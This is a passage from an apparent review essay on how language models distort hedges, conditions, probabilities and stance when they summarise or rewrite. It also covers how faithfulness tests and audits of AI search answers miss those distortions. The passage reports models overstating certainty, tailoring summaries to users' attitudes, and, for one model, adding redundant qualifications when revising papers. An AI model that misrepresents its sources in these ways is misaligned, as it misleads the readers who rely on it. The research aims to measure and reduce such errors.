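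The results for uncertainty look much worse, but the task was less clear. The more the 100 numbers in a forecast varied, the less certain it was. Among forecasts near 50%, the standard deviation was about 7 percentage points in the least certain and about 1.6 in the most certain. No convention determines whether a spread of 7 points is "somewhat certain" or "highly uncertain", so a model that used a middling phrase for every forecast was not obviously wrong. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the answers against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57, still far below its 0.96 for likelihood.

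The two scales describe different things, and a summary could confuse them. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of a flood and describes that estimate as "highly certain". If a summary describes the flood as "highly certain", the phrase has moved from the estimate to the event. This would be a severe case of proposition drift, but the experiment could not detect it because the models gave their two answers separately.

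### What "likely" means to a model and to a reader

A phrase conveys a probability only if writer and reader attach similar numbers to it. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) describes a study, published in npj Complexity, in which he and his colleagues compared the percentages that people and language models assign to words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain". The two tended to agree on extremes such as "impossible" but differed sharply on words in between. As an illustration, he says a model might use "likely" for 80% when a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. Changing "he" to "she" in a prompt, or English to Chinese, could also shift the models' estimates.

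With those illustrative figures, the direction of the error depends on who wrote the word. If a model turns a source's 80% into "likely", the reader understands 65%, which is 15 points too low. If a person writes "likely" to mean 65%, a model that converts it to a number gives 80%, which is 15 points too high. If one model turns 80% into "likely" and another of the same kind turns it back, they recover the 80%, so a test with models at both ends would miss both errors.

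Other studies report more favourable results. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that most models, like people, give higher numbers to phrases such as "highly likely" than to "very unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared models with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people and concluded that the models' use of such words is largely consistent with human norms. However, a few models performed no better than chance on a test of converting words to numbers and back.

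The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can rank "likely" above "possible" and below "almost certain", as people do, and still put "likely" at 80% where people would put it at 65%. These two figures are illustrative and shouldn't be quoted as the measured gap between models and people. People also assign different probabilities to the same word, so any single human figure stands for a range.

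### Agreement that passes through two models

People also use AI to write messages and to summarise the ones they receive. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opinion survives both steps. The team used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five positions from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", with "Neutral" in the middle. A model received a proposition and a position and wrote an argument of up to 100 words. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose the position it expressed. The team ran 100 trials for each proposition and position.

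With the standard prompts, GPT-4.1 did best of the nine models, recovering the original position 68.6% of the time. Random guessing would have recovered it 20% of the time. GPT-5.4 recovered it 59.3% of the time with the standard prompts and 77.5% with a more elaborate setup.

GPT-5.4 almost always preserved strong positions (99.6% for "Agree strongly" and 98.2% for "Disagree strongly"), but it preserved "Agree" only 14.7% of the time and "Disagree" 13.6%. About four-fifths of its errors turned a moderate position into the strong one on the same side. Neutral messages also often became opinions. GPT-5.4 rarely reversed a position completely (1.8% of all messages), but GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 18%.

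All nine models made positions stronger more often than they made them weaker. One could object that an argument for "Agree" looks much like one for "Agree strongly", since both give reasons for the same side. Liu and colleagues point out that confusion between the two, if it worked equally in both directions, would also turn strong positions into moderate ones. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a short one-sided text may sound strong whoever writes it. The models also composed arguments from a label instead of rewriting a person's own words, so the percentages may not apply to someone who asks AI to polish a carefully qualified letter.

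In a small study, nine people read 100 arguments by GPT-5.4 on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". Most readers took all 20 arguments meant to agree with the proposition as disagreeing with it, so GPT-5.4 had reversed the position while writing. GPT-5.4 also consistently read the arguments meant to disagree moderately as disagreeing strongly, but most readers did not, so that error arose in reading. Individual readers matched the majority's label 74% of the time and GPT-5.4 matched it 47% of the time, though each reader's own vote counted towards the majority. The study shows that errors occur in both writing and reading, but not how common each kind is, because it covered only one proposition, and an unusual one, since GPT-5.4 rarely reversed positions overall.

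A summary of public comments that changed "agree" to "agree strongly" would misreport the public in much the same way that changing "may" to "will" would misreport a scientist. Strength of agreement is still different from probability, since someone can strongly support a fuel tax while being unsure what it will achieve.

### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If models tend to remove hedges, and scientists use models to edit their papers, published papers might contain fewer hedges than before. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, looked for such a change in 44,946 papers from four machine-learning and language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They compared papers submitted before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with later ones. In the abstracts, hedges such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive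 words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words.

The drop is relative to a low baseline. Abstracts in the collection average 177 words, so a fall of 0.43 hedges per 1,000 words means about one fewer hedge in every 13 abstracts.

Jang and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with AI editing that removes caution. They argue that a change in the field's norms would also have made assertive words more common. The decline in hedging appeared at both conferences with papers from both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR, so a change in the mix of conferences doesn't explain it. But the study compares only two periods, although the use of AI spread gradually, and it doesn't identify which papers were edited with AI. It also doesn't adjust for topic. Research on language models grew greatly in the same years, and papers that report benchmark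 scores may need fewer hedges than papers that propose explanations.

A rough calculation also suggests that AI editing doesn't explain all of the 22.8% fall in hedging. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the later papers and the other abstracts hadn't changed, the modified ones would have had to lose practically all their hedges to produce the fall. But in Belem and colleagues' experiments, models removed many hedges while keeping or even adding others. AI could still account for most of the fall if AI editing was much more common at these conferences than in computer science generally, or if researchers had begun to imitate its style in their own writing.

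## What faithfulness tests for summaries detect

Few developers can read every AI summary beside its source, so they rely on automatic tests of faithfulness. Most tests do one of four things: check whether the source entails the summary, compare answers to questions about the two texts, split the summary into small claims and check each one, or have an LLM judge grade it. All four can miss proposition drift, for different reasons. A constructed source sentence helps to show why:

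> If the study keeps its funding, there is a 60% chance that the health agency will confirm by 2030 that the solvent causes kidney cancer. Early data suggest that the solvent may raise workers' lifetime risk of the disease by 20%, from 10 to 12 in 1,000.

| What changed | Constructed summary | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation became existence | "If the study keeps its funding, there is a 60% chance that the solvent causes kidney cancer." | Does not follow |
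| Condition dropped | "There is a 60% chance that the health agency will confirm by 2030 that the solvent causes kidney cancer." | Does not follow |
| Relative risk became absolute | "Early data suggest that exposed workers may have a 20% lifetime risk of kidney cancer." | Contradicts it |
| Hedge dropped | "The solvent raises workers' lifetime risk of kidney cancer by 20%, from 10 to 12 in 1,000." | Does not follow |

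The source puts the exposed workers' risk at 1.2%, so a 20% lifetime risk is about 17 times too high. How each kind of test works suggests which of these summaries it should flag. No tests were run for this analysis, and a real system could do better or worse.

### Entailment checks

An entailment classifier labels a summary by whether it follows from the source, contradicts it or does neither. A perfect classifier would label none of the four summaries as following from the source, and only the one giving a 20% lifetime risk as contradicting it. The other three make claims that the source neither establishes nor rules out. For example, the solvent could have a 60% chance of causing cancer, but the source doesn't give that probability. A test that counts only contradictions as errors would miss the errors in these three.

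In long documents, these tests can also miss the loss of a condition stated far from the forecast it applies to. *SummaC*, by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source and, in its simplest version, keeps the best match. Suppose all the forecasts in a report assume continued funding, as explained on page 2, and a sentence on page 40 gives the agency a 60% chance of confirming the link by 2030. A summary that repeats the forecast without the funding condition passes with no classifier error, because the sentence on page 40 entails it. A summary can also omit a comparison group undetected if only the methods section defines it.

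### Question answering

Another approach is to write questions about the summary, answer them once from the summary and once from the source, and compare the answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) introduced a well-known version in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. Their system picks names and noun phrases in the summary and generates questions that have them as answers. This is good at detecting a wrong name or place. A hedge such as "may" is neither a name nor a noun phrase, so no question has it as the answer.

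A natural question for the summary without the "if" is "What is the chance that the agency will confirm the link by 2030?" The answer from both texts is 60%, so the summary passes. The summary without the hedge also passes when the question is "By how much does the solvent raise the risk?", because the answer from both texts is 20%. The question "What is the exposed workers' lifetime risk?" should reveal the 20% error, provided the answering model returns "12 in 1,000" from the source and not the nearby "20%".

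Detecting the change from confirmation to existence depends on whether the system can decline to answer. The source does not say how likely the solvent is to cause cancer. A model that must give an answer will probably return 60%, the only probability of that form in the source sentence, and the summary will pass the test.

A question-based faithfulness test can detect that a summary left out a condition only if one of its questions is about that condition. No question written from the summary will be, and those written from the source might not cover it either. KEEP-Bench avoided this problem by starting from a known condition in each source.

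### Splitting a summary into claims

A long summary can be right in most places and wrong in one, so many tests split it into "atomic" facts, check each against the source and report the share that the source supports. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) show how this splitting can lose context. Their example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One system, RefChecker, extracts the fact that France has a population of 64.5 million and puts the year and the exclusion in separate facts. Anyone who checks the first fact alone can't tell which year or territory the figure refers to.

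Splitting a sentence into separate claims distorts a condition more than it distorts a date. "The solvent is cheap and toxic" can be split safely because it is true exactly when both of its parts are true. "If the study keeps its funding, the agency will probably confirm the link" can't be split this way, because it asserts neither that the study will keep its funding nor that the agency will probably confirm the link. *CLATTER* (2025) prompts a model to split a claim into atomic components and to accept the claim if the document entails every one. This rule is sound only if the components together mean the same as the claim. Even a simple description can be split incorrectly. The prompt's own components for "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" include "the doors are paint".

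Suppose a splitter drops the "if" clause from a faithful summary and extracts the claim "there is a 60% chance that the agency will confirm the link by 2030". It would extract the same claim from a summary that had already lost the condition, so the two summaries must receive the same verdict. A strict checker will reject both, wrongly rejecting the faithful one, while a lenient checker will accept both. If the test also splits the source, it may remove the condition there too, and then even a strict checker will accept both summaries.

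Researchers have proposed several standards for splitting a sentence into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) requires that each claim contain at most one assertion, that the claims together cover the sentence, that every entity appear in at least one claim, and that no two claims nearly repeat each other. These rules explicitly protect the study, the agency and the solvent, but only the general coverage requirement protects "if" and "may". *DecMetrics* (2025) similarly scores splits on completeness, correctness and lack of overlap. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) comes closer to protecting these words by requiring "semantic integrity", meaning that a claim must keep enough information to avoid any inconsistency or ambiguity with the original, so a claim that loses its "if" fails.

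When every qualifier is kept inside one long claim, a single wrong year makes the whole claim count as false. TriQua instead stores a core fact with separate qualifiers, such as its time, place, cause, source or constraints, and scores each part. Liu and colleagues tested it on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9 and had the smallest average error of the three methods compared, although RefChecker's correlations were about as high.

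The format can include an "if", but the score covers only what the summary contains. A summary that misstates the condition as "if the study doubles its funding" would score 50%, because one of its two parts is wrong. A summary that omits the condition would score 100% if the checker accepts the core claim, since that is its only part. Biographies are also an easier test for qualifiers than forecasts, since most facts about a person's life do not depend on an "if".

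The method used to split a text into claims also affects the percentages. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another 32.9. If each biography contained one unsupported claim, the error rate would be about 5% with the first method and 3% with the second. Rates from tests that split text differently are not directly comparable.

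### Grading by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read the whole source and the whole summary, so it doesn't have to split them and risk losing a condition. It can also recognise a paraphrase that an older classifier would reject. But its verdict depends on its instructions, and an instruction to check only whether the source "supports" the summary leaves the judge to decide whether a missing "may" matters.

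*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single question with 30 written by a language model, in five groups of six. The judge scores a summary from 1 to 10 on each question. A small neural network, trained on English examples, then uses the five group averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful. The method is meant for judging summaries in languages with few human labels.

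One group of six questions is about certainty. It covers tentative claims presented as definite, unwarranted words such as "proves", the accuracy of probabilities, missing hedges, the attribution of claims, and hypotheses presented as established facts. Other groups cover invented causal links, exaggerated scope and the omission of "a critical qualifying condition". This list is unusually good for detecting drift. It should catch the summary without the hedge, and the question about qualifying conditions directly covers the missing "if".

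The judge could still miss the change from confirmation to existence when answering the question on probabilities, which is whether their "magnitude and wording" match the source. The summary keeps the 60% and the word "chance", but it is unfaithful because the 60% now refers to a different event. The judge would have to catch this error under a more general question about unsupported claims.

Sheth and colleagues validated the final verdicts, not the answers to individual questions. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faithful texts and the share of unfaithful texts that a test identifies correctly. Guessing gives 50%. With their largest Qwen model as the judge, the method reached 74.9% on news summaries in eight languages, compared with 72.0% for the best existing method. It used a different set of questions for answers based on retrieved passages, and reached 81.6%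 in four languages.

A test with a balanced accuracy of 75% still makes many errors. If it correctly classified 75% of faithful summaries and 75% of unfaithful ones, and 10 of 100 summaries were unfaithful, it would flag about 30, of which only seven or eight would be unfaithful. Averaging can also hide a single fault. A summary that drops only an "if" might score 10 on the question about missing conditions and 1 on each of the other five questions in that group, for an average of 2.5. The results do not show how often the judge answers the certainty questions correctly, so they cannot be used to calculate how often it detects lost hedges.

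### What benchmarks count as an error

The tests need examples with known errors, and the labels on those examples determine what a good score means. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov presented an influential early collection, FRANK, in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021). Its annotators sorted errors in news summaries into types that included a wrong entity, a wrong predicate (what the sentence says about the entity) and a wrong circumstance, such as the time or place. A lost condition or hedge could count as a wrong predicate or circumstance, but it had no type of its own.

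*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) combined several such datasets into AggreFact. To make their labels compatible, it reduced the error types to mistakes in noun phrases and mistakes in predicates, each either intrinsic (misrepresenting the source) or extrinsic (adding to it). Replacing "may cause" with "causes" would presumably be an intrinsic predicate error, in the same category as replacing "bought" with "sold". A detector could therefore do well on that category without detecting any missing "may".

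Later benchmarks test summaries by modern language models. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had people mark doubtful passages and label them by how harmful they were, from "benign" to "unwanted". The scale helps separate a harmless addition from a misleading one, but it does not identify which part of a claim changed. The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by how often its own classifier finds their summaries inconsistent with the source. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark introduced in December 2024, uses several LLM judges to decide whether a long answer is fully grounded in a supplied document. Both give each model a single overall score. A model could score much better by inventing fewer names while dropping as many conditions as before.

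Researchers can also insert known errors and count how many a test finds. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020) used inserted errors to train a classifier in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They swapped names, numbers and pronouns and added or removed negations, which software can do easily. Removing an "if" is harder to automate, because the remaining sentence has to stay grammatical and someone has to confirm that the condition mattered. Belem and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, trying their judge on sentences deliberately made more or less certain. That test does not show whether the judge would notice a 60% probability attached to a different event.

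### Finance texts with built-in traps

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, treat lost qualifiers as a separate category of error. The team, at the bank BNY, had a language model write 200 fictional finance texts, each designed either to provoke one of ten errors in a summary or to serve as an easy control. For "omission of qualifiers", they asked for at least four or five heavily qualified claims, with phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval". For "over-generalisation", every claim had to be narrow. In one example, the use of digital advice tools rose by 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter, and a summary might wrongly report the 12% as a worldwide figure. Another category covers invented causal links.

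Two of the constructed summaries fit these categories well because they omit qualifiers, "may" in one and "if" in the other. The 20% lifetime risk is harder to place because the number is correct, though it could count as a numerical error. The change from confirmation to existence fits no obvious category except "unsupported inference".

GPT-4.1 judged each summary twice, and the team counted it as faulty if either judgement found an error. This catches more errors than a single judgement would, but it also raises more false alarms. If each judgement wrongly flagged 10% of faithful summaries, and the two were independent, together they would flag 19% (1 − 0.9²). Two judgements by the same model probably share many mistakes, so the second may add fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

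The main experiment tested methods that look for errors without reading the source. One of them, semantic entropy, has a model answer the same request several times and measures how much the meanings differ, on the theory that invented details vary from one attempt to the next. This failed almost completely on the finance texts, where software grouped all the summaries of a text as having the same meaning in 99% of the faulty cases. Asking a model to repeat a summary is therefore a poor way to find a lost qualifier, whether the model made the same mistake each time or the grouping was too coarse to separate "may acquire" from "will acquire".

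Other methods did somewhat better. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it gives a faulty summary a higher error score than a faultless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best method scored 0.61 on summaries by GPT-4.1 mini and 0.75 on those by GPT-5.4. These results combine all ten error types, so we can't tell from them how often the methods detect omitted qualifiers. The texts may be the more useful contribution, because anyone who adopts their design knows in advance which qualifiers a summary is likely to lose.

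### Scoring a claim against the paper's own evidence

All the tests so far treat the source as correct, so they cannot detect a summary that faithfully repeats an exaggerated abstract. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper. Its system finds the relevant passages, tables and figures, then gives each claim an overstatement score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated).

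The dataset contains 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models annotated them, with and without comments from the papers' peer reviewers. To check the automatic scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 sets of claims and evidence on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha between the scores and their ratings was 0.62, which is respectable for such a subjective judgement. But 30 sets are too few to show whether the scores are equally reliable for lost hedges, widened populations and invented causes.

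James and colleagues also tried four wordings of a finding about embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The evidence was the same for each wording.

| Wording of the claim (shortened) | Overstatement score |
|---|---|
| Observations "suggest" that movement towards the origin is "one of several dynamics" | 0.10 |
| The embedding space "is directed towards the origin" during training | 0.20 |
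| There is a "consistent inward movement", which "clarifies" under-represented regions | 0.60 |
| "We formally prove" that embeddings converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, but the wordings differ in more than confidence. "Formally prove" implies a mathematical proof, while the paper has only experiments, and "clarifies" adds an effect that the experiments did not measure. A single score combines all these changes, so a writer who receives a 0.6 needs the accompanying explanation to know what to fix.

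The method was built for claims by a paper's own authors, but the same comparison would also work for an AI summary of the paper. It could flag "the solvent raises workers' risk" when the data only suggest it, even if the abstract had already dropped the hedge. It would work less well for the 60% forecast, because a paper's evidence rarely shows how likely an agency is to make an announcement.

### Would an audit of AI Overviews count a drifted claim?

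Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above its search results, with links to sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026 and split them into claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then checked 98,020 claims against the pages the overviews cited.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
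| Clear | The source directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The source supports it in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The sources conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited source mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The audit counts claims with the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of all claims. A drifted claim often fits none of the three. If an overview drops an "if" or a "may", the source still discusses the subject, so the claim is not omitted, and the source does not contradict it. The checker will probably choose "clear" or "vague", both of which count as supported.

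"Vague" also covers claims that do not follow from the source. In one example from the instructions, an overview says a phone has an improved camera, while the source mentions only "several hardware upgrades". That claim would fail a strict entailment test.

Hedged claims may not reach the checker, because the instructions for splitting exclude "speculative" statements, with "The company may benefit in the future" as an example. The splitter could therefore discard a faithful statement that the solvent may raise the risk of cancer, but it would keep a statement that the solvent raises the risk, which the checker might well accept. As a result, the audit could give an overview credit for the overstated claim but not for the accurate one.

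Two other instructions would help. The splitter must keep attributions, so that "John Smith said the law would take effect in July" doesn't become a statement about the law alone. This can't restore an attribution that the overview dropped. The checker must also check that each number belongs to the right entity, not just that it appears somewhere in the source. That should catch the error with the 20% lifetime risk. It might also catch a number moving from "the agency confirms" to "the solvent causes", if the model treats these as different things to which a number can belong.

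Xu and colleagues had two people check 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label, and 98 were correct. A separate check of the splitter found that only 1.7% of the claims it extracted were wrong, but that it had missed about 17% of the facts in the overviews. These are good results for the task as the team defined it, but people who apply the same five labels as the model will overlook the same problems, so their agreement with it does not show that the labels capture drift.

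The 11.0% is also too high in some respects. The team did not collect the text of social media pages. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The audit also flagged some correct weather forecasts, such as a chance of rain, because the cited page had changed by the time the team saved it. The audit did not measure proposition drift, so the 11.0% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for it.

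Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements in overviews for health questions from September 2026, whereas Xu and colleagues had found 94.8% of health claims consistent with their sources. The two studies used different questions and tests. Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 detailed health questions from a benchmark, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which produced only 74 overviews on health. Agnoli and colleagues also used an entailment-style classifier with two main verdicts, supported and unsupported, and no "vague" category for partial matches.

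Their classifier's verdicts matched those of human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support that the classifier had missed, and the 56.7% figure includes a correction for such errors. But the verdict "unsupported" covers both invented instructions and lost conditions. The team's clear example is an invented instruction to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared in an overview but in none of the cited pages.

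Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, which count appropriate hedging as part of accuracy. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points, and this score was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported them. Grading against medical standards may penalize a missing "may" that passes a comparison with the sources, but it measures the quality of the advice rather than the summary's faithfulness.

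### What a benchmark for drift would record

A benchmark for proposition drift would have to start from the probabilities and hedges in the source and record what each one is about. For the summary that turned confirmation into existence, one entry could look like this:

| Part | Source | Summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 60% | 60% | Kept |
| Kind of number | Probability of an event | Probability of a fact | Changed |
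| Proposition | The agency confirms that the solvent causes cancer | The solvent causes cancer | Changed |
| Condition | The study keeps its funding | The study keeps its funding | Kept |
| Time frame | By 2030 | None | Dropped |
| Holder | Not stated | Not stated | Kept |

Other entries would need the population, the comparison group and the baseline risk. The annotators would have to read the whole document to fill in the source column, because a condition may be many pages from its number. They would also need a separate label for summaries that leave out an entire claim. KEEP-Bench had no such label.

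A summary can change a claim without making an error. By the extension rule, "at least 60% by 2035" would follow from the source if the summary kept the condition. Annotators therefore need to judge, for each entry, whether the source entails the new claim and, if not, whether the figure is now too high, too low or impossible to compare. They will sometimes disagree about what "may" means in the source, and the benchmark should then keep their separate labels instead of forcing a majority verdict.

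Each drifted summary also needs a faithful partner of about the same length that differs in only one part. A test detects the drift only if it flags the drifted summary but not its partner. The pairs would show whether a test responds to the missing "if" or just to short summaries. Measuring how common each kind of drift is in practice would require a second set of summaries, written by models without any inserted errors.

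Evaluators should report results separately for each part of a claim, which requires many examples of each part. If a test caught 18 of 20 missing conditions, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it caught 180 of 200, the range would narrow to about 85% to 94%.

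## Why models change claims and what reduces it

Shortening is the most obvious reason claims change. Hedges and conditions take up words, and a sentence usually stays grammatical without them. Belem and colleagues tested this explanation on scientific findings rewritten by models and found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the original. But telling a model to write like a New York Times journalist still raised certainty after they adjusted for length, similarity of meaning and the choice of model.

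They also separately examined rewrites within one word of the original's length. In the news task, several models still made about 45–55% of these sound more certain. Shortening contributes to the change but doesn't fully explain it, at least for single sentences. Shortening probably matters more in a test like KEEP-Bench, where most models left out nearly all of the text.

### The style of news

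Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the certainty of many more findings when asked for news instead of a paraphrase, but asking for news had much less effect on Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.4 nano. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept those words in its news version, while Claude began with "Scientists have discovered".

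The models and findings were the same in both tasks, so the request for journalism clearly made a difference. The models plausibly learned this habit from journalists, but that is a guess. Journalists' own versions of these findings changed certainty much less often, according to the same LLM judge, so the models weren't just reproducing average science news. The models also changed the certainty of many sentences when they weren't asked for news.

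### Training, belief and the user's opinions

Developers usually train a model further using people's preferences between answers. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well. If raters like confident answers, this training could remove hedges. In a 2024 study of question answering that Belem and colleagues cite, Zhou and colleagues found that models began to favour words that strengthen certainty after this stage. They also found that raters had penalised expressions of uncertainty.

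That is good evidence about how models answer questions, but it doesn't show that the same training makes them drop "may" from someone else's sentence. Researchers could test this by having one model rewrite the same sentences before and after it is trained on ratings.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect the same cause. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a "research preview", overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak support because it concerns only one model, and a preview may have had as much training on ratings as a finished product.

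Newer models complicate the explanation because some make the opposite error of adding qualifications that the source doesn't support. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predated ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, the originals and GPT-4o's revisions both contained 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.47 in GPT-5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. Across all types of paragraph, GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the papers' claims, while no other model retracted more than 1%.

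Later versions add many hedges, which would be unexpected if training on ratings simply taught models to avoid them. The effect of training may depend on who does the rating. AI reviewers gave the revised paragraphs lower scores after the researchers removed the qualifications, while human readers in a small study found the revisions harder to read than the originals. A model trained on AI reviewers' scores might therefore learn to hedge more, but Liao and colleagues did not test how training affects hedging.

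Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims they already support. They compared how strongly each model supported or opposed each finding with the change in certainty when the model rewrote it. The rank correlation was about −0.1, too weak to be meaningful. Training data could still have an influence, because a model might replace a cautious sentence with a more familiar phrasing even if it would reject the claim when asked about it directly. Belem and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that familiarity is one reason models changed scientific findings more often than X-ray sentences, which describe patients the model has no information about.

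According to the University of Pennsylvania's page on overstated research, models can also change their summaries to suit a user's attitudes, so two people might get different accounts of the same paper.

### Abstracts that claim more than their papers

Sometimes the overstatement is already in the text that the model reads, which is often just the abstract because of paywalls and copyright. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared abstracts with the rest of their papers, using articles from eight MDPI journals. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion claimed it.

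The model rated all three sections for 14,149 articles. In six of the journals, which cover subjects such as healthcare, electronics and agronomy, the claims were weakest in the discussion. They were strongest in the abstract in some journals and in the conclusion in others. The humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections.

Nobody checked the ratings against human judgement. Thelwall argues that a check was unnecessary because the question was how a model would interpret the text. But the model had access to the whole article when it rated the abstract, and it didn't write any summaries. The study is therefore evidence that many abstracts sound bolder than their discussions, but it doesn't show that summaries of abstracts are more overconfident than summaries of full papers. Isch and colleagues compared those two kinds of summary for causal claims and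 found no detectable difference.

AI editing may also be changing the texts that models summarise. In the machine-learning abstracts that Jang and colleagues studied, hedges became rarer after ChatGPT's release, and the stock phrase "existing methods often" became about six times as common relative to the number of papers. If AI editing explains part of both changes, models are now summarising some texts from which AI editing has already removed hedges.

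### Does a lower temperature help?

At temperature 0, the least random setting, a model always picks the most probable next word (greedy decoding). Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this setting for important summaries. They made 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries at temperature 0 and report that generalised conclusions were "76% less likely" in these than at 0.7.

The 76% is a reduction in odds, calculated from an odds ratio of 0.24. If 70% of summaries at the higher temperature had a generalised conclusion, the same odds ratio would mean 36% at temperature 0. That would be a large improvement, but the share of summaries with a generalised conclusion would fall by about half rather than by 76%.

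Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. Greedy decoding increased the rate of changed certainty by 9–20%, depending on the model, compared with sampling at a temperature of 1 from the most probable words that together covered 90% of the probability. Most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain.

Both results could be right. Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to choose its most probable wording, which can help or hurt depending on whether that wording is faithful to the source. Suppose a model rewriting a hedged sentence gives "reduces" a probability of 60% and "may reduce" 40%. With ordinary sampling it keeps the hedge in 40% of attempts, and at temperature 0 it never does. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature 0 would preserve the hedge every time. Neither team tested this explanation.

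### Why asking for accuracy can backfire

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three prompts. One only asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
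| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Across the models, summaries had higher odds of overgeneralizing when the prompt asked for accuracy than when it was the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude improved when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the cause may resemble "ironic rebound" in people, where being told not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they acknowledge that this is untested.

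A simpler possibility is that the prompt made some summaries longer. A summary counts as generalised if even one of its sentences is. If each conclusion had an independent 20% chance of being generalised, a summary with four conclusions would count 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 20% for a summary with one.

Belem and colleagues had more success with instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. With all three instructions, the share of findings with changed certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions. Isch and colleagues reduced unhedged causal claims to an average of 5.0% by asking for caution.

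These instructions target different errors. "No inaccuracies" doesn't mention scope, and a model may treat a broad present-tense claim as accurate. "Leave the certainty unchanged" names the error that Belem and colleagues measured. A request for caution pushes a model toward weaker claims, but Isch and colleagues counted only errors that made claims stronger. A model that put "may" before every verb would therefore score very well on their measure and very badly on the one Belem and colleagues used.

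Liao and colleagues show that this overcorrection happens. When they asked models only to polish paragraphs, none added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. When they asked for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph, without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when it prepared a text for peer review. It added fewer when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, but still far more than when polishing.

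Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. They found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims or explanations, but most of the added qualifications they checked were redundant.

| Study | Models | Task | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
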